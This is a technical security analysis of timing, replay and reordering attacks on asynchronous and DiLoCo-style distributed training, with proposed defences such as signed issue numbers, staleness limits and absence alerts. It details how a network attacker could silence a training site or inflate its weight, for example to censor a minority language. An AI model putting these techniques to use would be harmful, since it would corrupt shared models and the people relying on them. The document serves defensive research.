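The experiments used models of 15 million parameters and five workers, each with text in a different language. In one test, the fastest worker sent 58% of all updates. Its updates were delayed by an average of 0.7 server updates, compared with 14 and 17 for the two slowest workers. HeLoCo reached a loss of 7.91, compared with 7.96 for momentum look-ahead and 8.29 for asynchronous Nesterov. In a second series with 13 combinations of worker speeds, HeLoCo beat look-ahead in 12, by at most 3.3%. With one fast worker and four that were 15 times slower, HeLoCo reached a loss of 7.64, while synchronous training reached 6.62 with the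 same amount of data.

None of these losses is close to the hundreds that Shah and Sun measured. Staleness here is counted in single updates, so 17 updates from five workers amount to little more than three rounds, and only the slow workers were that late. HeLoCo also multiplies each new contribution to the momentum by 0.1 and reduces the weight of each update, so one pseudo-gradient moves the model by a total of about 0.6 times its length instead of 7 times. The asynchronous Nesterov runs used an outer step size of 0.07, a tenth of the published value. These choices also limit the harm from a replay, whatever happens to the individual blocks.

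The block-by-block correction offers less protection against replay. A recent update usually points in roughly the same direction as the momentum it helped to create, so the server would probably accept a second copy unchanged. Accepting many copies would also shift the momentum the server uses to judge later updates. Al Asif and colleagues did not test replay, so both consequences are inferences from the algorithm.

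Their results by language show that delay can damage a model without causing collapse. When one worker became slower, the model got worse at that worker's language. With several very slow workers, the loss on the fast worker's language began to rise again during training while the slow workers' languages improved, and the average over all languages did not show this. The differences were much smaller when any worker could take over the language with the least training so far. An operator who can move data between sites therefore has a simple way to limit the damage from a delayed site.

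Correcting very old updates can be worse than discarding them. When more than three workers were at least six times slower than the fastest, discarding their updates improved both HeLoCo and look-ahead but made asynchronous Nesterov worse. Al Asif and colleagues suggest developing a method that decides which late updates to correct and which to discard.

### Methods that avoid stale updates

LACCO, which Kopyshevskiy and colleagues proposed in 2026, tries to hide communication time without letting updates become stale. Every worker keeps two versions of the model. While the average for one version is in transit, the worker trains the other for a full set of local steps, and then the two versions swap roles. The server never applies a pseudo-gradient from an earlier outer iteration. With up to 16 workers and 500 million parameters, LACCO achieved a lower loss than Delayed and Eager DiLoCo.

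*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) allows the workers' models to differ slightly. Each worker starts its next round from its own latest version while the models are being averaged in the background. When the average is ready, the worker applies its new pseudo-gradient to it. The workers therefore train from slightly different starting points, but each has completed the same number of outer steps. Some versions add a second exchange between pairs of workers to keep the models closer together.

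Both methods overlap ordinary transfer time with computation, but an attacker who delays a message beyond the next set of local steps can still make workers wait or weaken the averaging. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues state that LACCO does not address slow or failed workers.

### The search for a direct attack

A short further search in October 2026 found no published attack on DiLoCo-style training, whether through timing or forged contents, but it may have missed something. The closest result was *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023), which studies a different setup, where each machine holds a few layers of the model and passes its results to the next. The attacker controls one machine and either reverses the sign of the numbers it sends or replaces them with random ones. This attack changes the contents of messages rather than their timing,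 so its results can't be used to estimate the effect of a late or repeated pseudo-gradient.

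## Can an attacker silence a site by making its messages late?

An attacker can silence a site by delaying its reports if the server goes ahead without late workers, as it does in Decoupled DiLoCo. The run continues, but the site's work stays out of the model. Delaying the server's messages to the site can instead give the site too much influence. Both effects follow from the published algorithm, but no published experiment appears to have tested them. The best experimental evidence comes from federated learning, where blocking a few clients reduced a model's accuracy on one class to nearly zero.

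### How the syncer merges the sites

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the syncer divides the model into 24 fragments and merges one fragment per step, so each fragment's turn comes every 24 steps. A merge works as follows:

1. After every local step, each learner sends the syncer a short report. For each fragment, it gives the steps the learner has taken and the tokens (pieces of text or image) it has processed since it last received a new version.
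2. The syncer waits for a quorum of K learners. The team set K to 1 in most experiments.
3. The syncer allows the other learners a grace window, which can last up to one training step.
4. It fetches the fragment from every learner that has reported. A missing learner gets a weight of 0.
5. It compares these fragments with its own previous version, merges the differences, applies the outer optimizer and sends out the new fragment.
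6. Each learner overwrites its own copy of the fragment and resets that fragment's counters to zero.

The weight of a learner's contribution is

w = tokens × (tokens / steps)

The first factor gives a learner more weight for processing more data, and the second for processing more data per step. If a learner always processes the same number of tokens per step, its weight is proportional to the number of steps it has taken since its last update.

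The syncer calculates the length of the grace window. Collecting the quorum, waiting and merging must fit within two training steps. If a step takes 5 seconds, the quorum 1 second and the merge 4 seconds, 5 seconds are left for waiting. A safety factor of 0.8 reduces the window to 4 seconds.

### Holding a report on its way to the syncer

In this example, if a site's report arrives more than 5 seconds after the syncer starts collecting, the syncer gives the site a weight of 0 and merges the fragment without it. The site then overwrites its own copy with the merged fragment and permanently loses its last 24 steps of work on that fragment. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team also tried letting learners keep part of their own version, but complete overwriting worked best with larger numbers of learners.

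One missed merge does little harm, so an attacker has to repeat the attack for every fragment. Withholding all of a site's reports would silence it. A constant delay might not, because the learner reports after every step and a report that misses one merge could arrive in time for the next. The published algorithm doesn't specify whether the syncer accepts such an old report.

The silenced site would look healthy because its chips would keep training. The team's main measure of efficiency, goodput, is the share of available chip time spent on useful training steps, and it doesn't show whether the syncer merged the results.

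An attacker could also slow the merge itself. Slowing it from 4 seconds to 8 cuts the grace window in the example from 4 seconds to 0.8, so sites that the attacker never touched may miss the window. Or the attacker could let a site's report through and then hold the fragment that the syncer tries to fetch. The published algorithm gives no time limit for fetching, so this might stall the whole run unless the actual software has one.

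### Holding an update on its way to the site

Suppose the attacker lets everything from the site through but blocks the new fragments that the syncer sends back. The learner keeps training on its old version, and its counters keep growing because only a new fragment resets them. After 96 steps without an update instead of the usual 24, it has four times its normal weight. The table shows this learner's share of the merge among eight learners of equal speed, under plain weighted averaging.

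| Steps since the last update | Weight compared with the others | Share of the merge |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 48 | 2 | 22% |
| 96 | 4 | 36% |
| 168 | 7 | 50% |
| 240 | 10 | 59% |
| 2,400 | 100 | 93% |

With 5-second steps, the isolated site supplies half of every merge after 14 minutes. These figures are calculated from the published formula, not measured.

A long gap between updates isn't harmful in itself, since the original DiLoCo worked well with 500 local steps between exchanges. The danger is that the isolated learner influences the others without receiving their corrections. A one-parameter model can illustrate this. The best value is 0 for the data at seven sites and 8 for the data at the eighth, so the best compromise is 1. Between merges, each learner moves its copy 10% of the way towards its own best value, and the syncer then takes the weighted average of the copies.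 Starting from 1, ten merges give these results:

- Without interference, the model stays at 1.
- If the attacker silences the eighth site, the model falls to 0.35 and continues towards 0.
- If the attacker blocks updates to the eighth site, the model rises to 5.0.

If the eighth site's weight had been fixed, the model would have reached only 2.6, so the growing counters caused much of the damage. An attacker who knows what data each site holds can therefore choose between removing one site's influence and exaggerating it. The example leaves out momentum.

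An ordinary network outage would be less harmful because it usually blocks traffic in both directions. The syncer then receives no reports from the site and gives it a weight of 0. When the connection returns, the learner receives the waiting fragments and resets its counters.

If the attacker delays every update by the same amount instead of blocking them, the counters look normal because they measure the time since the last delivery, not the age of what arrived. A fragment that arrives 72 steps late still resets them to zero, although the learner is now training on an old version. The weight doesn't grow, but the syncer receives work based on a model 72 steps older than the counters indicate. The system also attaches a vector clock (each machine's record of the latest known step of the others) to its messages, which could reveal the delay, but the weight formula doesn't use it.

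### Age limits, recovery and the merge rule

The team writes that its method never updates the model with a gradient computed on an earlier version. This is true in that the syncer always compares a learner's fragment with its own recent version. But if the learner has missed several updates, the difference also pulls the model back towards the old version, just as a replayed fragment would. Shah and Sun point out that the outer optimizer does not adjust for an update's age.

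The appendices describe a recovery procedure for learners that have failed, been away too long or just joined. Such a learner copies the model and optimizer state from a healthy learner, then applies the fragments that the syncer has sent in the meantime. The process may take at most 24 syncer steps, which limits how stale a recovering learner can be. The team describes no similar limit for a learner that keeps training and reporting without receiving updates. The simplest fix would be to cap the weight or reject a fragment whose step counter is far above 24. This would stop the growth in the table, but not the constant delay.

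Recovery may also let an attacker stall the run. The team writes that copying the state does not block the other learners until the 24-step limit is reached, which implies that it can block them afterwards. The team calculates that the system loses no time if sending one copy of the model takes no longer than six training steps, but loses as much time as conventional training does if it takes 24. An attacker who forces a site into recovery and then slows the copy might therefore stop the healthy sites too.

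The table of shares assumed plain averaging, which the team uses only for the embedding layer (the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers). For the other layers, it uses radial-directional averaging, which averages the lengths and directions of the pseudo-gradients separately:

merged update = (weighted average length) × (direction of the weighted average of the unit vectors)

A unit vector is a pseudo-gradient scaled to length 1. The team found that pseudo-gradients from different learners are almost perpendicular. With eight equally weighted learners, the cosine between the merged update and any one learner's pseudo-gradient is then 0.35. If the isolated learner has four times the weight of each of the others, its cosine rises to 0.83, so the merged update points mostly in that learner's direction.

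Radial-directional averaging gives some protection if the isolated learner has also moved further than the others. If its pseudo-gradient is twice as long, plain averaging raises the cosine to 0.95, while radial-directional averaging keeps it at 0.83. But the rule doesn't prevent the attack, because it also makes the merged update longer. With the same outer step size, the model would move 1.14 times the length of a normal pseudo-gradient in the isolated learner's direction, compared with 0.73 times under plain averaging.

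### What the failure tests measured

The team tested how much the quorum and grace window matter by training a 2-billion-parameter model on eight learners, using two generations of chips. The slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added another 10% variation in speed. The scores are averages over seven text and seven vision benchmarks.

| Setting | Goodput | Text | Vision |
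|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight (K = 8) | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for one (K = 1), no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one (K = 1), with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the window, the syncer usually merged only one learner at a time, and the vision score fell by nearly a third. With the window, the scores were about as good as when the syncer waited for every learner. The small differences between these last two settings may be due to chance, since individual benchmarks moved by up to 7 points in either direction.

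This test shows that model quality can fall sharply while goodput stays at 100%. An attacker who delays seven of the eight sites could bring back one-learner merges even in a run with a grace window. The damage might be greater than in the test, where different learners took turns, because the attacker could let the same site through every time.

In a separate test, the team simulated hardware failures in a system of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average. Eight learners trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Goodput was 88%, compared with 58% for a conventional cluster that could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Douillard instead compares the 88% with 27%, the goodput of a cluster that couldn't continue this way. The failures did almost no harm to the model, which scored 69.8 on text with or without them, and 58.6 on vision with them and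 58.8 without.

This is strong evidence that the system withstands random failures, but much weaker evidence that it withstands a targeted attack. The random failures removed 12% of the available training time, but they were spread over all eight learners, so the model still learned from each learner's data. Silencing one site completely removes a similar share of the work, one eighth or 12.5%, but all of it comes from that site, and the model cannot make up for the loss of data that only that site holds. The simulated failures also took chips out of service, whereas a network attacker leaves them running and can block traffic in one direction indefinitely.

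### When one site's data are unlike the others'

If all eight sites draw from the same well-mixed data, the model loses little when one of them falls silent. The average of seven gradients points the same way as the average of eight, with a random error about 7% larger. Training for longer can make up for that.

If the silenced site holds data that no other site has, more training doesn't help. Severi and colleagues, whose attack on selected clients came up earlier, measured this directly. As a benchmark for the worst case, they gave the attacker perfect knowledge of which 15 clients held the target class, and blocked all of them from the start. Accuracy on that class fell to 0% on all three datasets. Blocking 15 clients at random had little effect by comparison:

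| Dataset | No attack | 15 random clients blocked | All 15 holders of the class blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 80% | 82% | 0% |
| Pictures of clothing | 55% | 50% | 0% |
| Encyclopedia texts | 53% | 45% | 0% |

This case is a better match for a run across data centers than the tests in which the attacker blocked five clients. With only eight sites, one site may be the only holder of a language or subject, and blocking it removes all of that data. The public may know which site that is, for instance if local law requires the data to stay in one country. Severi and colleagues suggest that a government or company might use such an attack to censor a minority language in a word-prediction model.

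In a test with clothing images and encrypted traffic, an attacker who could see only 20 of the 60 clients still reduced accuracy on the target class by about 44% of its original value.

Severi and colleagues also tested a defence called UpSampling. The server uses the attacker's method to find clients whose participation improves the model on a chosen class, then doubles their chance of being selected in later rounds. The table gives final accuracy on one class when the attacker could see only encrypted traffic.

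| Dataset | Clients blocked | No attack | Attack | Attack with UpSampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 80% | 76% | 89% |
| Pictures of clothing | 5 | 47% | 39% | 71% |
| Encyclopedia texts | 5 | 54% | 12% | 84% |

The model did better with the defence than it had without an attack, because the server selected clients with the rare class more often. The server also had an advantage over the attacker because it could examine each client's update separately.

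But UpSampling works only if some clients with the necessary data can still reach the server. In these tests, at least 5 of the 15 could. If the attacker blocks the only site that holds Finnish text, the server has no other Finnish updates to favor. UpSampling also needs test data for the group it is meant to protect, so an operator has to know in advance which groups might be at risk.

A server can produce the same bias without an attacker. Hard, Girgis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning*, describe a common practice in which the server invites more clients than it needs, uses the fastest and discards the rest. In one simulation, only the 800 slow clients, out of 3,400, had examples of the digits 0 to 4. They found that existing methods, including an asynchronous one, struggled to learn from severely delayed clients. They also note that giving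 late updates less weight still biases the model against slow clients.

Hard and colleagues' alternative, FARe-DUST, uses late updates without applying them directly to the shared model. The server adds each late update to the total for the round in which the client started. It picks one of these past totals and applies it to the latest model to create a "teacher". New clients train on their own data while also learning to match the teacher's predictions, which passes on some of what the slow clients learned. In tests, this method and a second new one were more accurate for slow clients than existing methods. They might help against an attacker who delays updates, but not against one who withholds them, and the researchers did not test either attack.

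### Waiting or going ahead

The quorum determines what an attacker can do. With M learners, an attacker can silence up to M − K of them while the run continues. Holding back one more stops it. For eight learners:

| Quorum (K) | Most sites the attacker can silence without stopping the run | Fewest sites the attacker must hold to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 |

An attacker can easily stop a run that has a high quorum, but it is hard to do so unnoticed. If the quorum is low, the attacker can choose which sites contribute. A low quorum may still be a reasonable choice when all the sites hold similar data. If one site holds irreplaceable data, a long delay may do less harm than finishing with a model trained without that data.

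The choice matters more if one of the learners is malicious. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, analyze what happens when honest and malicious participants report at different rates. If f of N participants are malicious, their expected share of those reporting is approximately

f · p(B) / [f · p(B) + (N − f) · p(H)]

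where p(B) and p(H) are the probabilities that a malicious and an honest participant report in a given round. One malicious learner among eight has a share of 12.5%. If an accomplice on the network blocks half of the honest reports at random, the formula gives 22%. An accomplice who chooses which reports to block can do better. With a quorum of 3, the malicious learner can be one of three in every merge, and with a quorum of 1 it can be alone.

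Silencing honest sites can defeat defences that assume a limited share of malicious participants. Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours, typically requires at least 2f + 3 participants, where f is the number of malicious ones, so it needs five if one is malicious. A quorum below five would let an attacker break that condition at will. Chance alone can also break it in a long run. If each merge has a 0.1% chance of including too many malicious participants, and merges are independent, there is a 63% chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 merges. Maric and Abbas add, in a purely theoretical paper, that breaking the condition doesn't necessarily ruin the model.

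They recommend a minimum number of participants, below which the server waits or skips the round. This restores the defence's guarantee but lets the attacker stall the run again. They also suggest tracking how often each client takes part and capping the weight of any client whose rate is far from normal. The cap could limit a malicious participant that reports too often, but it would make the attack worse if applied to an honest site whose messages rarely get through.

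Removing unreliable sites has the same drawback, because an attacker who delays a site for long enough could get the operator to exclude it permanently. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, mentions giving less weight to repeatedly late clients or removing them, but warns that the server must still treat honest slow clients fairly.

A safer use of participation records is to alert the operator. Decoupled DiLoCo already logs which learners take part in each merge, so that engineers can repeat a run exactly. An operator could check this log for sites that are often missing and set a limit on consecutive absences. The syncer would go ahead without a site for, say, 50 merges and then pause until someone investigated. An attacker could still stop the run by delaying a site's messages until it reached the limit, but could no longer keep the site out of the model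 for weeks without being noticed. A site would have to count as absent whenever its contribution wasn't merged, even if it had sent a report. The operator would also need to watch for sites that stop receiving updates.

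## Which freshness checks stop replay and reordering, and what do they leave open?

Secure connections reject repeated and reordered packets but not repeated updates, so the server has to check for those itself. If it sends a one-time number with every model and accepts only one signed answer to each, an outsider can no longer replay anything. The outsider can still delay updates and, within limits, choose their order. A dishonest worker can still send old work as new.

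### How TLS numbers its records

TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, is an obvious choice for the link between a worker and a server. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) defines the current version. The sender splits its data into records of at most 16,384 bytes and encrypts each one with a key that only the two ends hold. Both ends count the records from zero and use their own counts in encryption and decryption, so the count is never sent. If the receiver expects record 8 and an attacker delivers record 7 again, or record 9 early, decryption fails and the receiver must close the connection.

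The count returns to zero whenever the two ends change keys, which is safe because old records don't decrypt under the new key. With AES-GCM, a widely used cipher, the sender must change keys before encrypting about 24 million full records. That is roughly 390 gigabytes, or 16 copies of a 12-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter.

An attempted replay therefore breaks the connection, which only delays the update. But TLS records don't expire, so a record that an attacker holds for an hour still decrypts if the connection stays open. TLS also keeps order only within a connection. Workers A and B have separate connections to the server, so an attacker can slow A's connection and let B's update arrive first without violating the protocol. All the reordering in the earlier examples with A, B and C was across connections.

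### Sliding windows for packets that arrive out of order

IPsec, which encrypts traffic between whole sites, works on individual packets that may arrive out of order, so it puts a sequence number in each packet and tolerates some reordering. In *IPsec Anti-Replay Algorithm without Bit Shifting*, published by the internet standards body IETF, the receiver remembers the highest number it has authenticated, WT, and keeps a window of the last W numbers, from WT − W + 1 to WT.

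Suppose W is 64 and the highest number so far is 1,000, so the window runs from 937 to 1,000:

- Packet 990 arrives for the first time. The receiver accepts it and marks 990 as seen.
- Packet 990 arrives again. The receiver rejects it as a duplicate.
- Packet 936 arrives for the first time. The receiver rejects it because it can no longer tell whether it has seen it.
- Packet 1,001 arrives. The receiver accepts it and moves the window up by one.

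Oryx Embedded, a software vendor, publishes code in which the receiver checks the window first and then verifies that nobody has altered the packet. The window check is fast, so the receiver wastes little effort on duplicates. The receiver must move the window only after the second check, because otherwise a forged packet with a huge sequence number would make it reject all the genuine ones.

An attacker can make the receiver discard a packet by holding it until the window has moved past it. On a link of 5 gigabits per second with packets of 1,500 bytes, 64 packets pass in about 0.15 milliseconds, so the attacker only has to hold the packet longer than that. The sender's software would normally detect the loss and resend the data under a new number, so the result is again a delay. A larger window reduces the problem.

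An operator also has to make sure the replay check is on, because it can be optional. IETF's *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, a draft revision of the standard, lets the receiver decide whether to use it and allows it only together with the integrity check. DTLS, the version of TLS for networks that may lose or reorder packets, uses a similar window, and its replay check is also optional.

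### Sequence numbers without cryptography

Machines in a data center often exchange updates by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine's network card writes directly into another machine's memory. RDMA packets carry sequence numbers, but in the common forms of the protocol no cryptographic check protects them. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker who can inject packets into such a network and guess the connection's identifiers can get a forged packet accepted. The 24-bit sequence number has only about 17 million possible values, so it gives little protection against an attacker who can send packets quickly.

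Packet sequence numbers are designed to detect lost packets, and they do that well. They stop an attacker only if a secret key protects them, as in TLS and IPsec. Some newer network cards can add this protection to RDMA traffic by encrypting it with IPsec in hardware.

### Where the connection's protection ends

Even a perfectly configured connection leaves several ways for an old update to reach the server.

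TLS itself allows one kind of replay. A worker that has connected before can save a round trip by sending "early data" with its first message. Ordinary TLS data depends on a random number that the server picks for each connection, so a recording of it is useless later. Early data is encrypted before the server picks that number, so an attacker can record it and resend it in a new connection. Rescorla's TLS specification requires each server machine to accept the same early data at most once, which still allows 20 copies if 20 machines share the work. TLS software must leave early data off unless the application turns it on, and a training system has no reason to do so, since a round trip takes far less time than sending a large update.

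The rules for early data also show why a time limit alone doesn't stop replay. A server can reject early data sent too long ago, but on the internet it has to allow around ten seconds for clock errors and slow delivery. Rescorla warns that an attacker could fit billions of replays into such a window, so the server also has to remember what it has already accepted.

Retries are a more serious problem because honest workers cause them. Suppose worker B sends an update and the server applies it, but an attacker blocks the server's reply. B's connection times out, so B reconnects and sends the update again. TLS accepts both connections because both are genuine, and a server without its own check applies the update twice. An attacker can therefore cause a replay without holding any keys. The attacker must block another reply for each extra copy, and B will eventually stop retrying, which limits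 the number of copies. But an extra copy matters more in DiLoCo than in ordinary training, since momentum makes each pseudo-gradient count several times. Rescorla notes that any application that retries has to handle duplicates across connections itself.

When a relay ends one connection and begins another, the count starts again. Rescorla states that the security analysis of TLS covers each connection separately, but not the two together.

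In some systems, workers save their updates as files in rented cloud storage and the server downloads them. TLS protects the upload and the download, but the file can stay in the storage bucket for any length of time between the two. If the server requests worker B's latest update, whoever controls the bucket can return last week's file over a new TLS connection. The file itself therefore has to include evidence that it is current.

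### What the worker should sign

The worker can attach a short record to each update and sign the whole record with one signature. The record includes a hash of the update, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a digit. Signing the hash is much faster than signing gigabytes of numbers, and the update can travel by any route.

| Field in the signed record | What could go wrong without it |
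|---|---|
| Run identifier and start number | An update from another run, or from before a restart, could fit the current one |
| Sender | The server wouldn't know whose key to check |
| Round and fragment | A piece of one layer could replace a piece of another that has the same size |
| Version label | The server couldn't check that the worker used the version it was sent |
| Issue number | The server couldn't tell a second copy from a new update |
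| Hash of the update | A relay could attach a new label to old contents |

A single signature must cover all the fields. If B signed the label and the hash separately, a relay could combine today's label with last week's hash, and both signatures would still be valid.

Each time the server sends a model to a worker, it attaches a new random issue number and records which worker received the number, for which round and fragment, and with which version. The worker has to include the number in its answer, and the server accepts only one answer per number.

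A simple count of messages would be weaker, because B's software may treat a retry as a new message and give the second copy the next number. The server then won't detect the duplicate. The issue number doesn't have this problem because B has only one number to answer, however often it tries. Rescorla describes a similar defence for early data, in which the server keeps a list of unused tickets and deletes each one as a client uses it.

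The list stays short because the server deletes closed issues and rejects any number it can't find. With eight workers, 24 fragments and one open issue per worker and fragment pair, the list has 192 entries.

### The acceptance rule

The server keeps the current run and start number, its current version, the list of open issues and a limit on staleness. When an update arrives, it does the following:

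1. Verify the signature, then calculate the update's hash and compare it with the signed one. If either check fails, reject the update.
2. Compare the run identifier and start number with the current ones. If they differ, reject the update.
3. Look up the issue number. If no such issue is open, reject the update.
4. Compare the sender, round, fragment and version label with the entry for that issue. If any of them differs, reject the update.
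5. Subtract the issued version from the current version. If the result is above the staleness limit, close the issue, discard the update and send the worker a new model with a new issue number.
6. Otherwise, close the issue and apply the update.

The server must verify a message's signature before changing the list. If it closed an issue based on an unverified message, anyone who learned the number could use it up with a forgery and lock out the honest worker.

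In a hypothetical example, run 12 crashed at version 41 and the operator restored it from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) made at version 30. The operator gave the second start the label 12/2. The server has since reached version 43, and its staleness limit is 5. It has three open issues: 701 for worker A with version 42, 702 for worker B with version 40, and 703 for worker C with version 36. Five messages arrive in this order:

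| Message | Signed run, issue and version | What the server does | Version afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh update from A | 12/2, issue 701, version 42 | Finds a staleness of 1 and applies it | 44 |
| Second copy of A's update | 12/2, issue 701, version 42 | Finds no open issue at step 3 and rejects it | 44 |
| Late update from C | 12/2, issue 703, version 36 | Finds a staleness of 8 at step 5, discards it and sends C a new model | 44 |
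| Update that B sent before A's | 12/2, issue 702, version 40 | Finds a staleness of 4 and applies it | 45 |
| Update B made before the crash | 12/1, issue 688, version 41 | Finds the wrong start number at step 2 and rejects it | 45 |

The fourth message shows that the rule doesn't prevent reordering. B sent its update before A did, and an attacker may have held it until after A's arrived, but the server still applies it because it is within the limit. If an asynchronous server had to apply updates in the order they were sent, it would have to wait for slow workers again.

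A server that averages several updates together gives the attacker less choice. If eight updates are on their way, an attacker could in principle deliver them in 40,320 orders. If the server averages whatever has arrived by a deadline, the order no longer matters, and the attacker can only choose among the 256 possible sets of updates that make the deadline. DiLoCo already merges updates this way. Choosing which updates are left out can still do a lot of harm when the sites hold different data.

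### Restarts and retries

The fifth message is dangerous because restoring a checkpoint also restores the server's earlier records. If the server saves its list of open issues with the model, issues closed since the checkpoint appear open again after a restart. An attacker who recorded the answers could then deliver them a second time. The version labels wouldn't help, because the server reuses the same version numbers after the restart.

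The start number solves this if it can never go backwards, so the operator has to store it outside the checkpoint. Otherwise, someone who controls the machine that runs the server could restore an old copy of everything, including the start number. The new number also makes the server reject every update that was in transit during the crash, and in DiLoCo each of those may contain 500 steps of work. Rescorla similarly recommends that a server that has just started refuse early data until anything an attacker could have recorded before the restart is too old to be accepted.

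The server also has to close the issue and apply the update as one operation. If it applies the update but crashes before recording that the issue is closed, it may accept a second copy after restarting. If it closes the issue first and crashes before applying the update, the update is lost. Losing an update is usually better than applying it twice, because DiLoCo tolerates missing messages well.

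When an honest worker resends an update, the server should reply that it already has it and send the next model. If the server only rejects the duplicate, the worker might keep retrying forever.

If several machines receive updates, they need a shared list of issues, or each may accept a copy of the same update. For early data, Rescorla advises making one group of machines responsible for each ticket. The server in Decoupled DiLoCo has one shard for each learner, so each shard could keep its learner's list.

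The worker also needs a check, because an attacker can replay an old model to it and make it do genuine new work on an outdated version. The server should sign each model with its version and issue number, and the worker should refuse any version lower than the last one it received. A worker can't know about a newer model that an attacker has withheld, but the server can tell from the issue number how old the worker's version was.

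### What the rule would change in Decoupled DiLoCo

The most worrying weakness in Decoupled DiLoCo was that an attacker could block the syncer's messages to one site and make that site's weight grow with every merge. The syncer could prevent this by putting an issue number on each new fragment it sends and accepting only one contribution from each learner per number. The learner would include that number in its next contribution to the fragment. If the attacker blocks the new fragment, the learner can only repeat the old number, and the syncer rejects its contribution, so the isolated site stops contributing to the model instead of coming to dominate it.

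The rule would also expose a constant delay, which the learner's counters don't detect. If every fragment reaches a site 72 steps late, the site's answers will refer to a fragment issued at least 72 steps earlier, so the syncer can apply its staleness limit to the true age.

Some useful work would be lost, because a site that misses one fragment through an ordinary fault would also have to sit out the next merge of that fragment. Most fragments should arrive in time, since the published design normally completes an exchange well before the fragment's next turn. These conclusions follow from the published algorithm, and no experiment has tested them.

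### Clocks, channels and logs built for faults

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes several mechanisms that keep messages in order, though the team built them to survive hardware failures. Learners and the syncer communicate over first-in, first-out (FIFO) channels, which deliver messages in the order sent. As with TLS, this preserves order within each channel but not between channels.

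The vector clock on every message shows how recent the sender's information is. Suppose the syncer is at step 500 and receives a message from learner 3 whose clock reads 498 for learner 3 and 404 for the syncer. The learner has been working normally, but nothing the syncer sent after step 404 had reached it. Step counts alone would not reveal this. A syncer that acted on the gap of 96 steps could detect blocked updates without any new messages. However, a malicious learner could write false numbers in its own clock, whereas it can't invent a random issue number that it never received.

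The system uses the clocks to make consistent checkpoints without stopping the run. At a chosen step, the syncer saves its state and continues. When a learner first receives a message with that step in its clock, it saves its state too and reports this to the syncer in its next message. The syncer also adds to the checkpoint any messages that a learner sent before saving its state but that arrived afterwards. After a restart, the syncer processes these messages as if the learners had sent them again.

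This is a deliberate replay, and without it the restored system could lock up. The start number in the acceptance rule would exclude these messages, so the syncer would have to exempt the ones in its own checkpoint. The checkpoint would then need a signature, because anyone who could add a message to it could bypass the rule. An attacker could also keep a checkpoint from finishing by holding back one learner's reply. The team leaves failed learners out of the checkpoint, which should also limit this attack if the syncer treats a silent learner as failed.

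The recovery procedure for returning learners uses the clocks in a similar way. The returning learner records the clock on the first fragment it receives from the syncer, and the healthy learner sends its copy of the model only after it has received the same clock itself, so the returning learner misses no fragment. This freshness check relies on the order of events, so it works even if the machines' wall clocks differ.

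The most useful mechanism for investigating an attack is the event tape, the log that lets engineers repeat a run exactly. At each local step, the system records the vector clock, the number of tokens processed, and any failure or recovery. The team also built a simulator that writes artificial tapes with slow learners, temporary slowdowns and hardware failures. An operator could use it to write a tape in which one site always just misses the merge, then compare the resulting model with one from an undisturbed run. This would directly test several attacks that have so far only been calculated, without attacking a real network.

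### Upload windows when anyone can join

Systems that accept work from strangers need protection against dishonest participants. Templar, which trains language models over the open internet, pays participants for their pseudo-gradients. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2025) describes Templar's scoring system, Gauntlet, which counts only the pseudo-gradients that participants upload to cloud storage within a set time window.

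The window proves when a participant uploaded a file but not when they computed it, so they could upload an old pseudo-gradient again or copy someone else's. Gauntlet gives each participant different data and measures how much their pseudo-gradient reduces the loss on that data and on other data. An honestly computed pseudo-gradient should reduce the loss most on the participant's own data. A copy has no such advantage because someone else computed it on different data. The same test should catch an old pseudo-gradient if the data change every round.

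Gauntlet was designed to guard against dishonest participants, mainly those who want payment without doing the work. It offers less protection against an outsider on the network. If an attacker delays an honest participant's upload until after the deadline, that participant loses both the payment and its influence on the model.

Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on scattered machines, used DiLoCo for its 2024 run, INTELLECT-1. To protect against faults, its software removed machines that stopped sending regular signals and let new ones join. Its 2025 run, INTELLECT-2, took work from untrusted machines, so the company added a check that a text came from the model the worker claimed to have used. This resembles a version label that the server can verify. But the check covered generated texts, and a pseudo-gradient from hundreds of training steps is much harder to check.

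### What no freshness check can do

A freshness check can't make a withheld message arrive. A strict staleness limit also lets an attacker exclude a site by delaying its updates until just past the limit.

The age limit doesn't have to be strict to stop replay, because the server recognizes a second copy by its issue number, however old it is. The server needs the limit only to contain the harm a very old update can do, so an operator can set a generous one and give late updates less weight instead of discarding them.

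The rule also can't stop a worker with valid keys from relabelling old work, because the worker can request a new issue number and attach it to a gradient it calculated days ago. The record proves only which version the server sent, and the worker may have used a different one. This gap affects any defence that relies on the worker's label, including Kardam's.

The server can find such workers by repeating some of their work. It has to fix the data and the random seed for each task in advance so that it can reproduce the correct answer. Repeating 1% of all tasks, chosen at random after the answers arrive, adds about 1% to the training compute. A worker that cheats in all 128 rounds of a DiLoCo run then has a 72% chance of being caught at least once, but one that cheats in a single round has only a 1% chance. Different chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so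 the server has to accept small differences, and a careful worker could cheat within that margin without being caught.

### Telling an attack from congestion

A good record of times can help an operator tell a deliberate delay from a busy link. The server can use its own clock to measure the total time for each task, from sending the model to receiving the answer. To split this into computing time and travel time, the server needs the worker to sign the times at which it received the model and finished the work. The worker's clock must be roughly right, but an attacker who can delay messages can also disturb the protocols that set clocks, an attack Mizrahi analyzed.

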